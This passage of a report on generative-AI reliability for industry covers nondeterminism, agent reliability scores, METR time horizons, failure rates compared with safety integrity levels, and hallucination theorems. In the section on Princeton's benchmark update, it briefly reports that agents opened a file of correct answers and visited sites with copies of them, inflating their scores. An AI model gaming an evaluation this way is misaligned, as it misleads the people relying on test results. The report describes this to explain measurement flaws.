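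This can still be a good trade, because engineers can investigate a failure that recurs, and an inspector can reproduce a decision months later if the firm has kept the same installation. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference altogether, and there is at least one reason to be cautious about it in testing. If the model was almost equally likely to give a different answer, a single fixed answer hides this, while ten varied runs would have revealed it.

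A near tie matters because the input seldom stays exactly the same. Many chat services insert the current date into the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a user's message. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions whose answers do not depend on the date, varying only that date in an otherwise deterministic setup. Accuracy differed between the best and worst dates of 2024 by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and up to 14 on mathematics. No date was better for all models.

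The gap between the best and worst days of a year exaggerates what a user would notice from one day to the next. For one Llama model, the standard deviation over the year was only 0.78 percent of the average score. Six different wordings of the system prompt produced the same amount of variation, which suggests that the model reacts to any change in the prompt and not to dates in particular. In tests run twice a day for seven consecutive days, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 got identical scores within each day, but its score on one set of science questions varied by up to 4 percent over the week. A firm that ran its test twice in one afternoon would have missed this variation.

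*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) found that outputs varied more across paraphrases of a prompt than across repeated runs of the same prompt. The paper describes how a small change in wording can change which documents the software retrieves, and therefore the answer. The study tested systems that recommend products, but the same mechanism would apply equally to a maintenance chatbot that looks up documents before it answers.

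Strictly speaking, a reworded question is a new input, so a different answer does not violate repeatability. A technician who asks about the same fault in different words will still expect the same advice.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues try to cover these different problems with one framework. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control judge their systems, and arrived at four dimensions of reliability, which they measure with twelve scores.

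An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way each time it runs the same task under the same conditions. Outcome consistency is one measure of this. Other measures compare the agent's actions, their order, and the time and money it used across runs. An agent that reaches the right set-point by a different route each time has a consistent outcome, but its route will be hard to audit.

Robustness means continuing to perform when conditions change. The researchers reword the instructions, rename or reorder the fields in a database, and make software tools time out. They then divide accuracy after the change by accuracy before it. A result of 1 means the change did not reduce accuracy.

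Predictability means that a system's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it will succeed. It has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success, so that tasks with 80 percent confidence succeed 80 percent of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. If the erratic ticket sorter reports 90 percent confidence on every ticket, it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. It could not discriminate better before the output is drawn, because every ticket has the same chance of failure. The patchy system could discriminate much better, because a good confidence measure would in principle pick out exactly the tenth of tickets that the system always gets wrong.

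Safety, in this framework, means that failures have limited consequences. The score is

safety = 1 − (probability of breaking a rule) × (average severity when a rule is broken),

with a severity of 0.25 for minor violations, 0.5 for moderate ones and 1 for the worst. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because averaging it with the other dimensions would hide rare disasters. Their own formula has a milder form of the same weakness. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4 percent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that does something disastrous in 1 percent. A plant manager would not regard them as equally safe.

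Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separate reliability from capability, so none of these dimensions measures the probability of failure. An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. Their scores describe the pattern and severity of failures, and a buyer also needs the older measure, failure probability, to know how many to expect.

### What counts as a failure?

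To calculate any of these figures, someone has to decide which outputs count as failures. For conventional software, they can check outputs against the specification. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a general-purpose language model has no specification, so its reliability always depends on a chosen scoring rule. When they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 257 short programming problems, its success rate was 47.1 percent counting only the first attempt and 49.4 percent counting a success in any of three attempts.

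The choice of rule can matter far more than that. If Xin and colleagues had required identical text at every server load, the standard software would have failed on 60 percent of the mathematics problems. They checked whether the final answer stayed the same, and by that rule it failed on 2.5 percent. On the other 757 problems where the text changed, the model wrote out its solution differently but reached the same answer. Similarly, a rule that requires a true statement would accept both versions of Feynman's birthplace, because Queens is part of New York City, but a rule that requires an exact match with a stored answer would reject one of them.

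A firm can avoid some of this by writing a specification for its own task, even though the model has no general one. ABB's system for generating control diagrams had to copy alarm settings from a plant's written requirements, and any engineer can check whether a setting matches. It is harder to check whether a model has clearly explained the likely cause of a fault, because hundreds of different explanations might be acceptable, and two experienced technicians may disagree about one that leaves out an unlikely cause.

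Such disagreement limits what a measured failure rate can show. Suppose two experts disagree about 5 of every 100 answers. A model could then be 100 percent reliable according to one and 95 percent according to the other, and more testing would not show which figure was right. Grading errors have a similar effect. When Princeton's researchers removed the affected tasks from one of their benchmarks, the scores for safety and predictability improved for almost every model.

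The firm can at least specify the parts of an answer it can check, such as the valve number, the tightening torque and the order of the steps, and leave the wording free. A demand for 100 percent reliability then has a definite meaning for the valve number and the torque. The firm would still have to decide whose judgement counts before the demand had any definite meaning for the clarity of the explanation.

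## How often do current models fail?

In recent tests on realistic work, generative models failed on about 3 to 75 percent of tasks, depending heavily on the kind of work. Even 3 percent is nearly 9,000 times the Six Sigma target of 3.4 defects per million. Failure rates are falling, but researchers disagree about how fast, and about whether newer models are becoming more predictable.

### Fifteen models, tested repeatedly

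Evidence from Princeton is more discouraging. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA contains 165 tasks that require an agent to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the answer key.

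They ran every task five times, at temperature zero if the model had such a setting. Their robustness tests used five rewordings of each task and a 20 percent chance of tool faults. After finishing a task, the agent had to rate its own confidence that it had succeeded. Princeton's tracker gives the scores:

| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest of 15 agents | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
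| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Tasks with no broken rule | 67% | 99% | 99% |

The best agent still failed on one task in five. Its outcome consistency was high compared with the others, but an agent can score well on this measure and still be inconsistent on many tasks. With five runs, a task that ends the same way four times scores 0.36, and one that splits three to two scores 0.04. An agent with the top score of 0.87 must therefore have had mixed results on 14 to 20 percent of its tasks, although the tasks did not change between runs.

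A low consistency score isn't always a bad sign, because a model that improves from never solving a problem to sometimes solving it becomes less consistent. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 because it failed most tasks on every run, while the lowest score, 0.55, belonged to an agent that was right about half the time. This effect may partly explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

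The discrimination scores are harder to excuse. They give the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The most accurate agent scored 0.54. If a firm had people check only the answers this agent flagged as doubtful, it would have done little better than checking answers at random. Calibration has improved in recent models, but that doesn't help anyone find individual failures.

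Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95 percent of their accuracy when tools failed, presumably because an agent can usually try again after a timeout. Rewording the requests lowered accuracy more. The most accurate agent kept about 90 percent of its accuracy, so its failure rate would have risen from 20 percent to about 28 percent.

Princeton has since added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 to its original set. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. On GAIA, however, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Reliability improved slightly on τ-bench, perhaps because its tasks are more structured.

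The same update repaired faults in the test. Agents had been able to open a file containing the correct answers, and in many cases had gone straight to websites with copies of them, which made models look better than they are. Agents had also failed every task with an Excel file because the test software lacked a component, which made models look worse. The evidence also comes from only two benchmarks, with one set of agent software for each, and there are so few airline tasks that each is worth almost 4 percentage points.

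### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, whose tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, uses its timings of human experts to ask how success changes with difficulty. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the human time to the chance of success. In its usual form the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the human time, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A task of length h has an even chance of success. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which the curve reaches 80 percent. Neither figure describes how long the model itself works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

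A model's time horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in 2025 but an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures that the forum user tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two figures imply that b is about 0.81. The same formula would then give GPT-5 a 99 percent horizon of about half a minute and a 99.9 percent horizon of less than two seconds.

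Such extrapolations show why METR doesn't publish horizons at 99 percent reliability. The tasks would have to be very short, and METR would need many more of them. A few faulty tasks could also distort the result. If a model fails on 1 percent of tasks, one wrong answer key in every hundred tasks would double its apparent failure rate.

The curve may also have the wrong shape for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Difficulty barely changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. An engineer who divided a 30-minute job into ten 3-minute jobs to make a model more reliable would therefore make each piece only slightly easier, while creating ten opportunities to fail.

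Horizons have grown quickly since GPT-5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50 percent horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

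In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results with much longer tasks. According to press coverage summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

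The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizon of any one model. In a note on its assumptions, METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Estimates of how long people take on the tasks are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in these human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

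### The march of nines

Engineers often describe reliability by counting nines: 99 percent is two nines and 99.9 percent is three. Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's driver-assistance software, calls the slow approach to high reliability a "march of nines". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine, and that each additional nine takes about the same amount of work. He said the team got through two or three nines in his roughly five years at Tesla.

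If each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, then preventing a single failure takes ten times as much work with each nine. Over 1,000 tasks, going from 90 to 99 percent reliability prevents 90 failures, while the same work to go from 99 to 99.9 percent prevents 9.

METR's curve implies a similar timeline. For tasks much shorter than the horizon, the failure rate is approximately (t / h)^b. With GPT-5's value of b, doubling the horizon cuts failures on a given short task by about 43 percent, so a tenfold cut takes about four doublings. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 to 4 months, each additional nine of reliability will take about 15 or 16 months, and getting from 90 to 99.999 percent will take about five years.

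That estimate assumes that failure rates decline smoothly, which nobody has shown at these levels. Longer horizons would not remove a fault unrelated to task length, such as a model's tendency to misread one abbreviation. Another reason for caution is that GPT-5's 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, one of the two figures used to calculate b, falls within Fithian's flat stretch.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since its 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at very similar rates. But individual releases can depart from this pattern. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was 49 percent longer than the earlier OpenAI model o3's, while its 80 percent horizon was only 25 percent longer.

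Princeton and METR measure different things, so Princeton's finding that reliability lags behind accuracy need not contradict METR's results. METR's horizons get longer when models succeed more often, whereas Princeton's reliability score leaves out the success rate. A new model could therefore fail half as often as its predecessor, and have a longer horizon at every success rate, yet be just as poor at recognising its remaining failures. A firm that checks every output would benefit fully from such a model, but one that wants to check only the doubtful outputs would still have trouble choosing them.

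### Success on ordinary work

METR's main tasks have clear instructions and results that software can grade. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers work closer to a normal job, the requests that OpenAI's own researchers give to coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October agents succeeded without human help on 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

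The type of task mattered even more. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79 percent of requests to monitor training runs (watching a long computation for signs of trouble), but on only 25 percent of requests to write the code that runs finished models for users. A single average across tasks would have misled a manager deciding whether to give agents either job.

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the increase since March can't be attributed to better models alone. People who trust an agent more may give it harder work, which would hide progress, while people who learn its weaknesses may stop sending it the jobs it fails, which would exaggerate it.

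Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do at work. Naam compared time horizons, meaning the length of task a model can complete with 80 percent success. The horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for matching models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also put the horizon of the best model available on September 1 at 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

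For a model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours and the same b as GPT-5, METR's formula would predict failure on about 1 percent of 12-minute tasks, not 20 percent. Some of the gap may come from Naam's method, which converts scores on a general index of AI ability into time horizons. Some may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, an objection that Naam addresses. But factory staff also make vague or impossible requests, and a firm has to plan for the resulting failures.

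Other tests on real work gave similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's own index of AI ability. METR's November update also included work that requires judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

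Hallucination rates are easy to misread because they do not all use the same denominator. The testing company Artificial Analysis takes the questions that a model did not get right and counts the share that it answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 53 percent of the company's difficult factual questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88 percent. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 41 percent of all the questions (0.47 × 0.88), less than half of what the 88 percent might suggest. Neither figure would apply to a chatbot that looks up answers in a plant's own manuals.

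### Measured rates beside the industrial targets

Failure rates in industrial studies tend to be lower than in these general tests, partly because the tasks are narrower. Bosch's maintenance chatbot and ABB's alarm settings had error rates of about 3 or 4 percent. Rates were much higher in messier conditions, such as when the troubleshooting assistant received poor questions or when agents controlled a real air-handling plant.

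These rates and the industrial targets have different units, so they can be compared only roughly. The failure rate of Bosch's chatbot is in the same range as that of a low-demand SIL 1 function. But a safety function is needed in an emergency, while Bosch's figure is an average over everyday questions. The chatbot could fail much more often in an emergency, when the readings would be unusual and the questions hurried.

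The gap is wider for a model that adjusts a plant once a minute. If 3 percent of its adjustments failed, and only one failure in a thousand were dangerous, its rate of dangerous failures would still be about 180 times the SIL 1 limit for continuous use.

| Failures per million tasks, parts or demands | Measured for generative models | Industrial targets |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 | OpenAI's agents, code for running models (750,000); troubleshooting assistant, poor questions (360,000); OpenAI's agents, monitoring training runs (210,000); Princeton's most accurate agent (200,000); air-handling agents (about 143,000) | None |
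| 10,000 to 100,000 | Bosch's maintenance chatbot (37,500); ABB's alarm settings (about 29,000) | SIL 1, low demand |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | None of these | SIL 2, low demand |
| 100 to 1,000 | None of these | SIL 3, low demand |
| 10 to 100 | None of these | SIL 4, low demand; Cpk of 1.33 (about 64) |
| 1 to 10 | None of these | Six Sigma (3.4) |
| Below 1 | None of these | Cpk of 1.67 (about 0.6) |

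## Is it proved that generative models must make errors?

Researchers have proved that certain kinds of generative model must make errors. In the simplest proof, the formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives any token a probability of zero, so a model that samples from its whole vocabulary can produce any text, including every false one. Kalai and Vempala (2023) mention this argument only briefly in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, because the probability may be tiny. In the customer-support example, lowering the temperature to 0.1 would make the system deny the refund about once in 1.6 quadrillion runs. A firm learns little from a proof that its failure probability is above zero unless the proof also gives a rate.

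### Facts that appear once in the training data

Kalai and Vempala derived such a rate for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, or tell from the records of other pumps which bearing a technician fitted to pump 17. The result applies to base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained further to act as assistants.

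Suppose the training data contain ten maintenance records: three about pump A, three about pump B, two about pump C, and one each about pumps D and E. Two of the ten records are about a pump that appears only once, so the singleton rate is 20 percent. This rate also estimates how often the next record will be about a pump that isn't in the data. To see why, we can remove any one record and treat it as the next to arrive. It would be about a new pump only if it was the record for D or E.

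A base model imitates its training text, so about a fifth of the records it writes will also concern pumps it knows nothing about. It will state a bearing for each, because real records do, and most of these guesses will be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

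Their proof shows that writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but wrong ones, with |V| and |E| texts in each. The researchers imagine a test in which half the texts are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random picks from E. They use the model as a judge, which accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If err_iiv is the judge's share of wrong verdicts ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the model's error rate when it writes is

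err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ.

Wrong verdicts lead to wrong texts in two ways. If the judge accepts a wrong text, the model writes that text with a probability above 1/|E|. If the judge rejects some share of real, valid writing, about the same share of a calibrated model's output must fall at or below that threshold. Each valid text in that share has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts together make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, and wrong texts make up the rest of the share. The term δ measures miscalibration, here the difference between how often real texts and the model's texts fall above the threshold.

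In the birthday example, the judge has never seen a fifth of the people, and it rejects their true dates. Those dates make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.10. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.0055. If δ is 0.01, the model must get at least about 18 percent of the answers wrong (0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.01).

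The version of the theorem that uses the singleton rate directly also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, to allow for chance in a sample of N training examples. This term is 0.005 with a billion examples, but 0.12 with a million and 0.90 with 10,000. For a model trained on 10,000 plant records with a singleton rate of 20 percent, the theorem therefore doesn't guarantee any errors, although the model would still have to guess about pumps it had never seen. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), Miao and Kearns found in simulations that hallucination varied with the novelty of the training set as the theory predicts.

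### Ways around the bound

Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". Real writing contains many statements that are not in the database, so the system is badly calibrated as an imitator of text, and the bound does not rule it out. Further training can likewise make a model less calibrated and more truthful. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), says that accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some questions are unanswerable, but that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain.

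The bound also doesn't cover every kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear many times in the training data, or about systematic facts such as sums. They also find none when the software can check an answer against a source document, because it can then discard wrong answers. Much industrial work allows this kind of check. For example, a tightening torque may be an arbitrary number, but the software can check it against the manual.

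Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that even an uncalibrated model will, with high probability, sometimes hallucinate if it produces statements outside its training data. They also proved that more data alone cannot prevent this. They assume that true statements are rare and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. These assumptions suit facts such as people's birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rule can get new sums right.

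Limited memory is another reason to expect errors. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, studied a model that must recognise a list of random facts without enough capacity to store them all. Even with perfect training data, a model that uses its memory most efficiently assigns high confidence to some false statements. Keeping a parts catalogue in a separate database avoids the problem, because the model no longer has to memorise the part numbers.

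### Why models guess

Finished assistants still guess when they could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues blame test scoring for models' guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". If an answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns none. Developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore end up with models that guess. The researchers made the same case in the 2026 *Nature* paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

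Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90 percent, the deduction is nine points. The expected score from guessing is now 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points for the model that is 60 percent sure, so it does better to abstain. This argument about incentives explains why guessing persists, but it doesn't prove that models must guess.

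A model also has to learn when to abstain, which can take a lot of data. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) calculates how much, assuming error-free examples. For arbitrary facts, the best policy is to answer what the training data contain and abstain on the rest. Rules with several variables are harder. Suppose a model has to learn from examples which combinations of temperature and pressure are acceptable, and these form a rectangle on a chart. If the model must never be wrong, no finite number of examples can guarantee that it will answer most questions for every possible mix of inputs. A finite number is enough if errors are penalized rather than forbidden, so a very low error rate can be achievable for a rule like this even when zero errors is not.

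### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, drew a more sweeping conclusion using a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century. They treat a model as a computable function, meaning one that a computer program can calculate, and they count any difference from the correct answer as a hallucination. They then list all the models of some kind, such as all those that finish within a certain time, and all the possible questions. The top-left corner of the resulting table might look like this:

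| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 7 | **1** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The last row adds one to each number on the diagonal, so model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on. No model in the list can answer every question correctly, however long the list is. Xu and colleagues then make the correct answer to question n differ from the answers of models 1 through n. Model 3, for example, is wrong on question 3 and every later question, so each model fails on infinitely many questions. The argument also works for a list of one model, so every computable model has some task on which it fails.

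Xu and colleagues start with the models and then construct a task that they will fail, whereas a factory starts with a task and looks for a model that can do it. An interlock with ten on-off inputs, for example, has 1,024 possible combinations. A program that stores the right response to each one makes no errors, and the diagonal argument does not rule out such a program. Xu and colleagues limit their claim to models used as general problem solvers. They also accept that their theorem about single models does not apply to a model with an outside source of knowledge, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

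Their paper contains a more practical warning about tasks that take too long to compute. Listing every ten-digit string of zeros and ones means writing 1,024 strings, but listing every forty-digit string means writing over a trillion. A model that has to answer quickly will fail at the longer task, however well it was trained. Engineers can check whether their task grows like this before they choose a model.

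Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) gave the most direct reply in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept that a model may fail on infinitely many inputs but point out that those inputs can be extremely rare. Suppose that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly fails on infinitely many questions but on about one request in a million.

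Suzuki and colleagues proved that, with enough correct training data, the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily small. Their proof uses a program that memorises questions and answers. For questions of up to 20 characters, made of 26 letters and a space, their formula requires more than 10^30 examples. They don't recommend this method, but use it to show that the diagonal argument can't explain the errors of real models, which must come from the data or the algorithm.

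Allowing a system to abstain also changes the diagonal argument. Some sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given program will ever stop, are undecidable, which means that no program can answer all of them correctly. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that a system can avoid wrong answers to such questions by abstaining, but that it must then leave some answerable questions unanswered. This obstacle disappears in decidable areas, such as arithmetic with addition only, where a program can in principle settle every question. Xu and colleagues still list this arithmetic as prone to hallucination, because the time it needs grows enormously with the length of the question. The two findings are compatible, because a question that can be settled in principle may take too long in practice. A firm with short questions may never notice this limit.

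One recent result rules out low error rates, but in a very abstract setting. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies a game in which an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and has to produce new strings that belong to it. For some collections of possible languages, no algorithm can keep its long-run hallucination rate below any fixed level short of 100 percent. But Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that an algorithm can eventually stop making errors if the possible languages can be put in a numbered list. Their result applies to a firm choosing among a limited set of document formats or programming languages.

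### Do errors compound until long outputs fail?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that models which write one token at a time are doomed for long outputs. He reasoned that if each token is wrong with probability e, and one wrong token ruins the answer, then n tokens are all correct with probability (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 1 percent per token, only 0.004 percent of 1,000-token outputs would be correct.

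The algebra is correct, but it assumes that every token is equally risky, that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute all three assumptions. They cite a measurement that only about 9 percent of tokens in ordinary text depend heavily on distant context. They call these key tokens and give them their own error rate:

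chance of a correct output ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k),

where k is the number of key tokens and e_non is the error rate of the others. If 90 of 1,000 tokens are key tokens with an error rate of 1 percent, and the others are almost always right, the chance of a correct output rises from 0.004 to about 40 percent.

This improvement comes from removing errors, not from concentrating them on the key tokens. At LeCun's error rate of 1 percent, 1,000 tokens contain ten errors on average. If all ten fell on the 90 key tokens, their error rate would be 11 percent, and the chance of a flawless output would be slightly lower than before. That chance also still falls towards zero as the number of key tokens grows. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that this number may stop growing in long texts, but they acknowledge nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on one benchmark.

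Their other objections to LeCun's argument are stronger. Errors tend to cluster, because a model that makes a mistake then writes text consistent with it. As with the steps of an agent's job, clustering leaves many more outputs flawless at the same average error rate. Models also correct themselves. If a model caught and repaired 99 of every 100 errors, its chance of getting 1,000 tokens right would rise to about 90 percent. For 100,000 tokens the chance would be only 0.005 percent, so very long jobs need either still better correction or a check on the finished work. The newest agents now complete week-long software tasks, which they could hardly do if LeCun's assumptions held with an error rate anywhere near 1 percent.

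### Which systems the proofs cover

| Argument | Systems it covers | What it rules out | What avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token has some probability | Models that sample from their whole vocabulary | A failure probability of exactly zero | Greedy decoding, or software that blocks invalid outputs |
| Kalai and colleagues | Calibrated base models asked for arbitrary facts | An error rate far below the singleton rate | Abstaining, or looking the fact up |
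| Das and Srivastava | Models that make new statements where true and false ones look alike | Zero errors, with high probability | Keeping to known statements, or learning a real pattern |
| Xu and colleagues | Models meant to solve every computable problem | Zero errors on all problems | Restricting the task |
| LeCun | Models with a fixed rate of independent, permanent errors | Long outputs without errors | Correcting errors, or keeping outputs short |

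None of these results establishes a minimum failure probability for every system on a restricted task. If the possible inputs are limited and each has a known correct answer, a stored table of those answers would make no errors, and a language model could in principle get as close to zero errors as required.

When the input doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer, there can be a minimum error rate for any system that has to answer. If a blocked filter and a worn pump are equally common and give identical readings, neither a person nor a machine can name the cause correctly more than half the time from those readings. The only ways to avoid guessing are to take another measurement or decline to answer. When the input does determine the answer, no theorem here rules out a failure probability of one in a million or one in a billion, but none shows that training a language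 model will achieve it.

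## How much testing would show that a model is reliable enough?

A firm has to test a model to find out whether it fails on one task in a thousand or one in a million, because no theorem establishes its failure rate. The simplest result to analyse is a test with no errors. Even then, the firm cannot conclude that the failure probability is zero, because a model that rarely fails will often pass a short test. The firm can only rule out failure probabilities high enough to make an error-free test unlikely.

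### Tests without a failure

A model with failure probability p completes n independent tasks from its operational profile without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below p, this chance must be no more than 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Showing that a model fails on fewer than one task in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure. The Six Sigma target of 3.4 defects per million takes about 880,000. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, apply the same rule to the safety integrity levels:

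| Target | Failure probability must be below | Flawless tests, 95% confidence | Flawless tests, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1, low demand | 1 in 10 demands | 30 | 46 |
| SIL 2, low demand | 1 in 100 demands | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 3, low demand | 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 4, low demand | 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| Six Sigma | 3.4 in a million opportunities | 880,000 | 1.35 million |
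| SIL 1, continuous | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 460,000 hours |
| SIL 4, continuous | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million hours | 460 million hours |

A model must fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. One that fails an average of once in 1,000 tasks has a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, while one that fails once in 10,000 has a 74 percent chance. A firm can plan a test that allows some failures, but it will need about 4,740 tasks to allow one failure and 6,300 to allow two.

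Testers who find a failure will want to fix the cause and start counting again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 finding by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. If the failure came on the 100th task, the firm would then have about 4,640 tasks left to run, instead of the 3,000 it would need if it started again. If the failure came late enough, keeping the record would leave fewer than 3,000 tasks, so a cautious firm would start again. This caution makes sense for language models because rewording the prompt, a common fix, can change the answers to unrelated questions.

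### Failure rates too low to test

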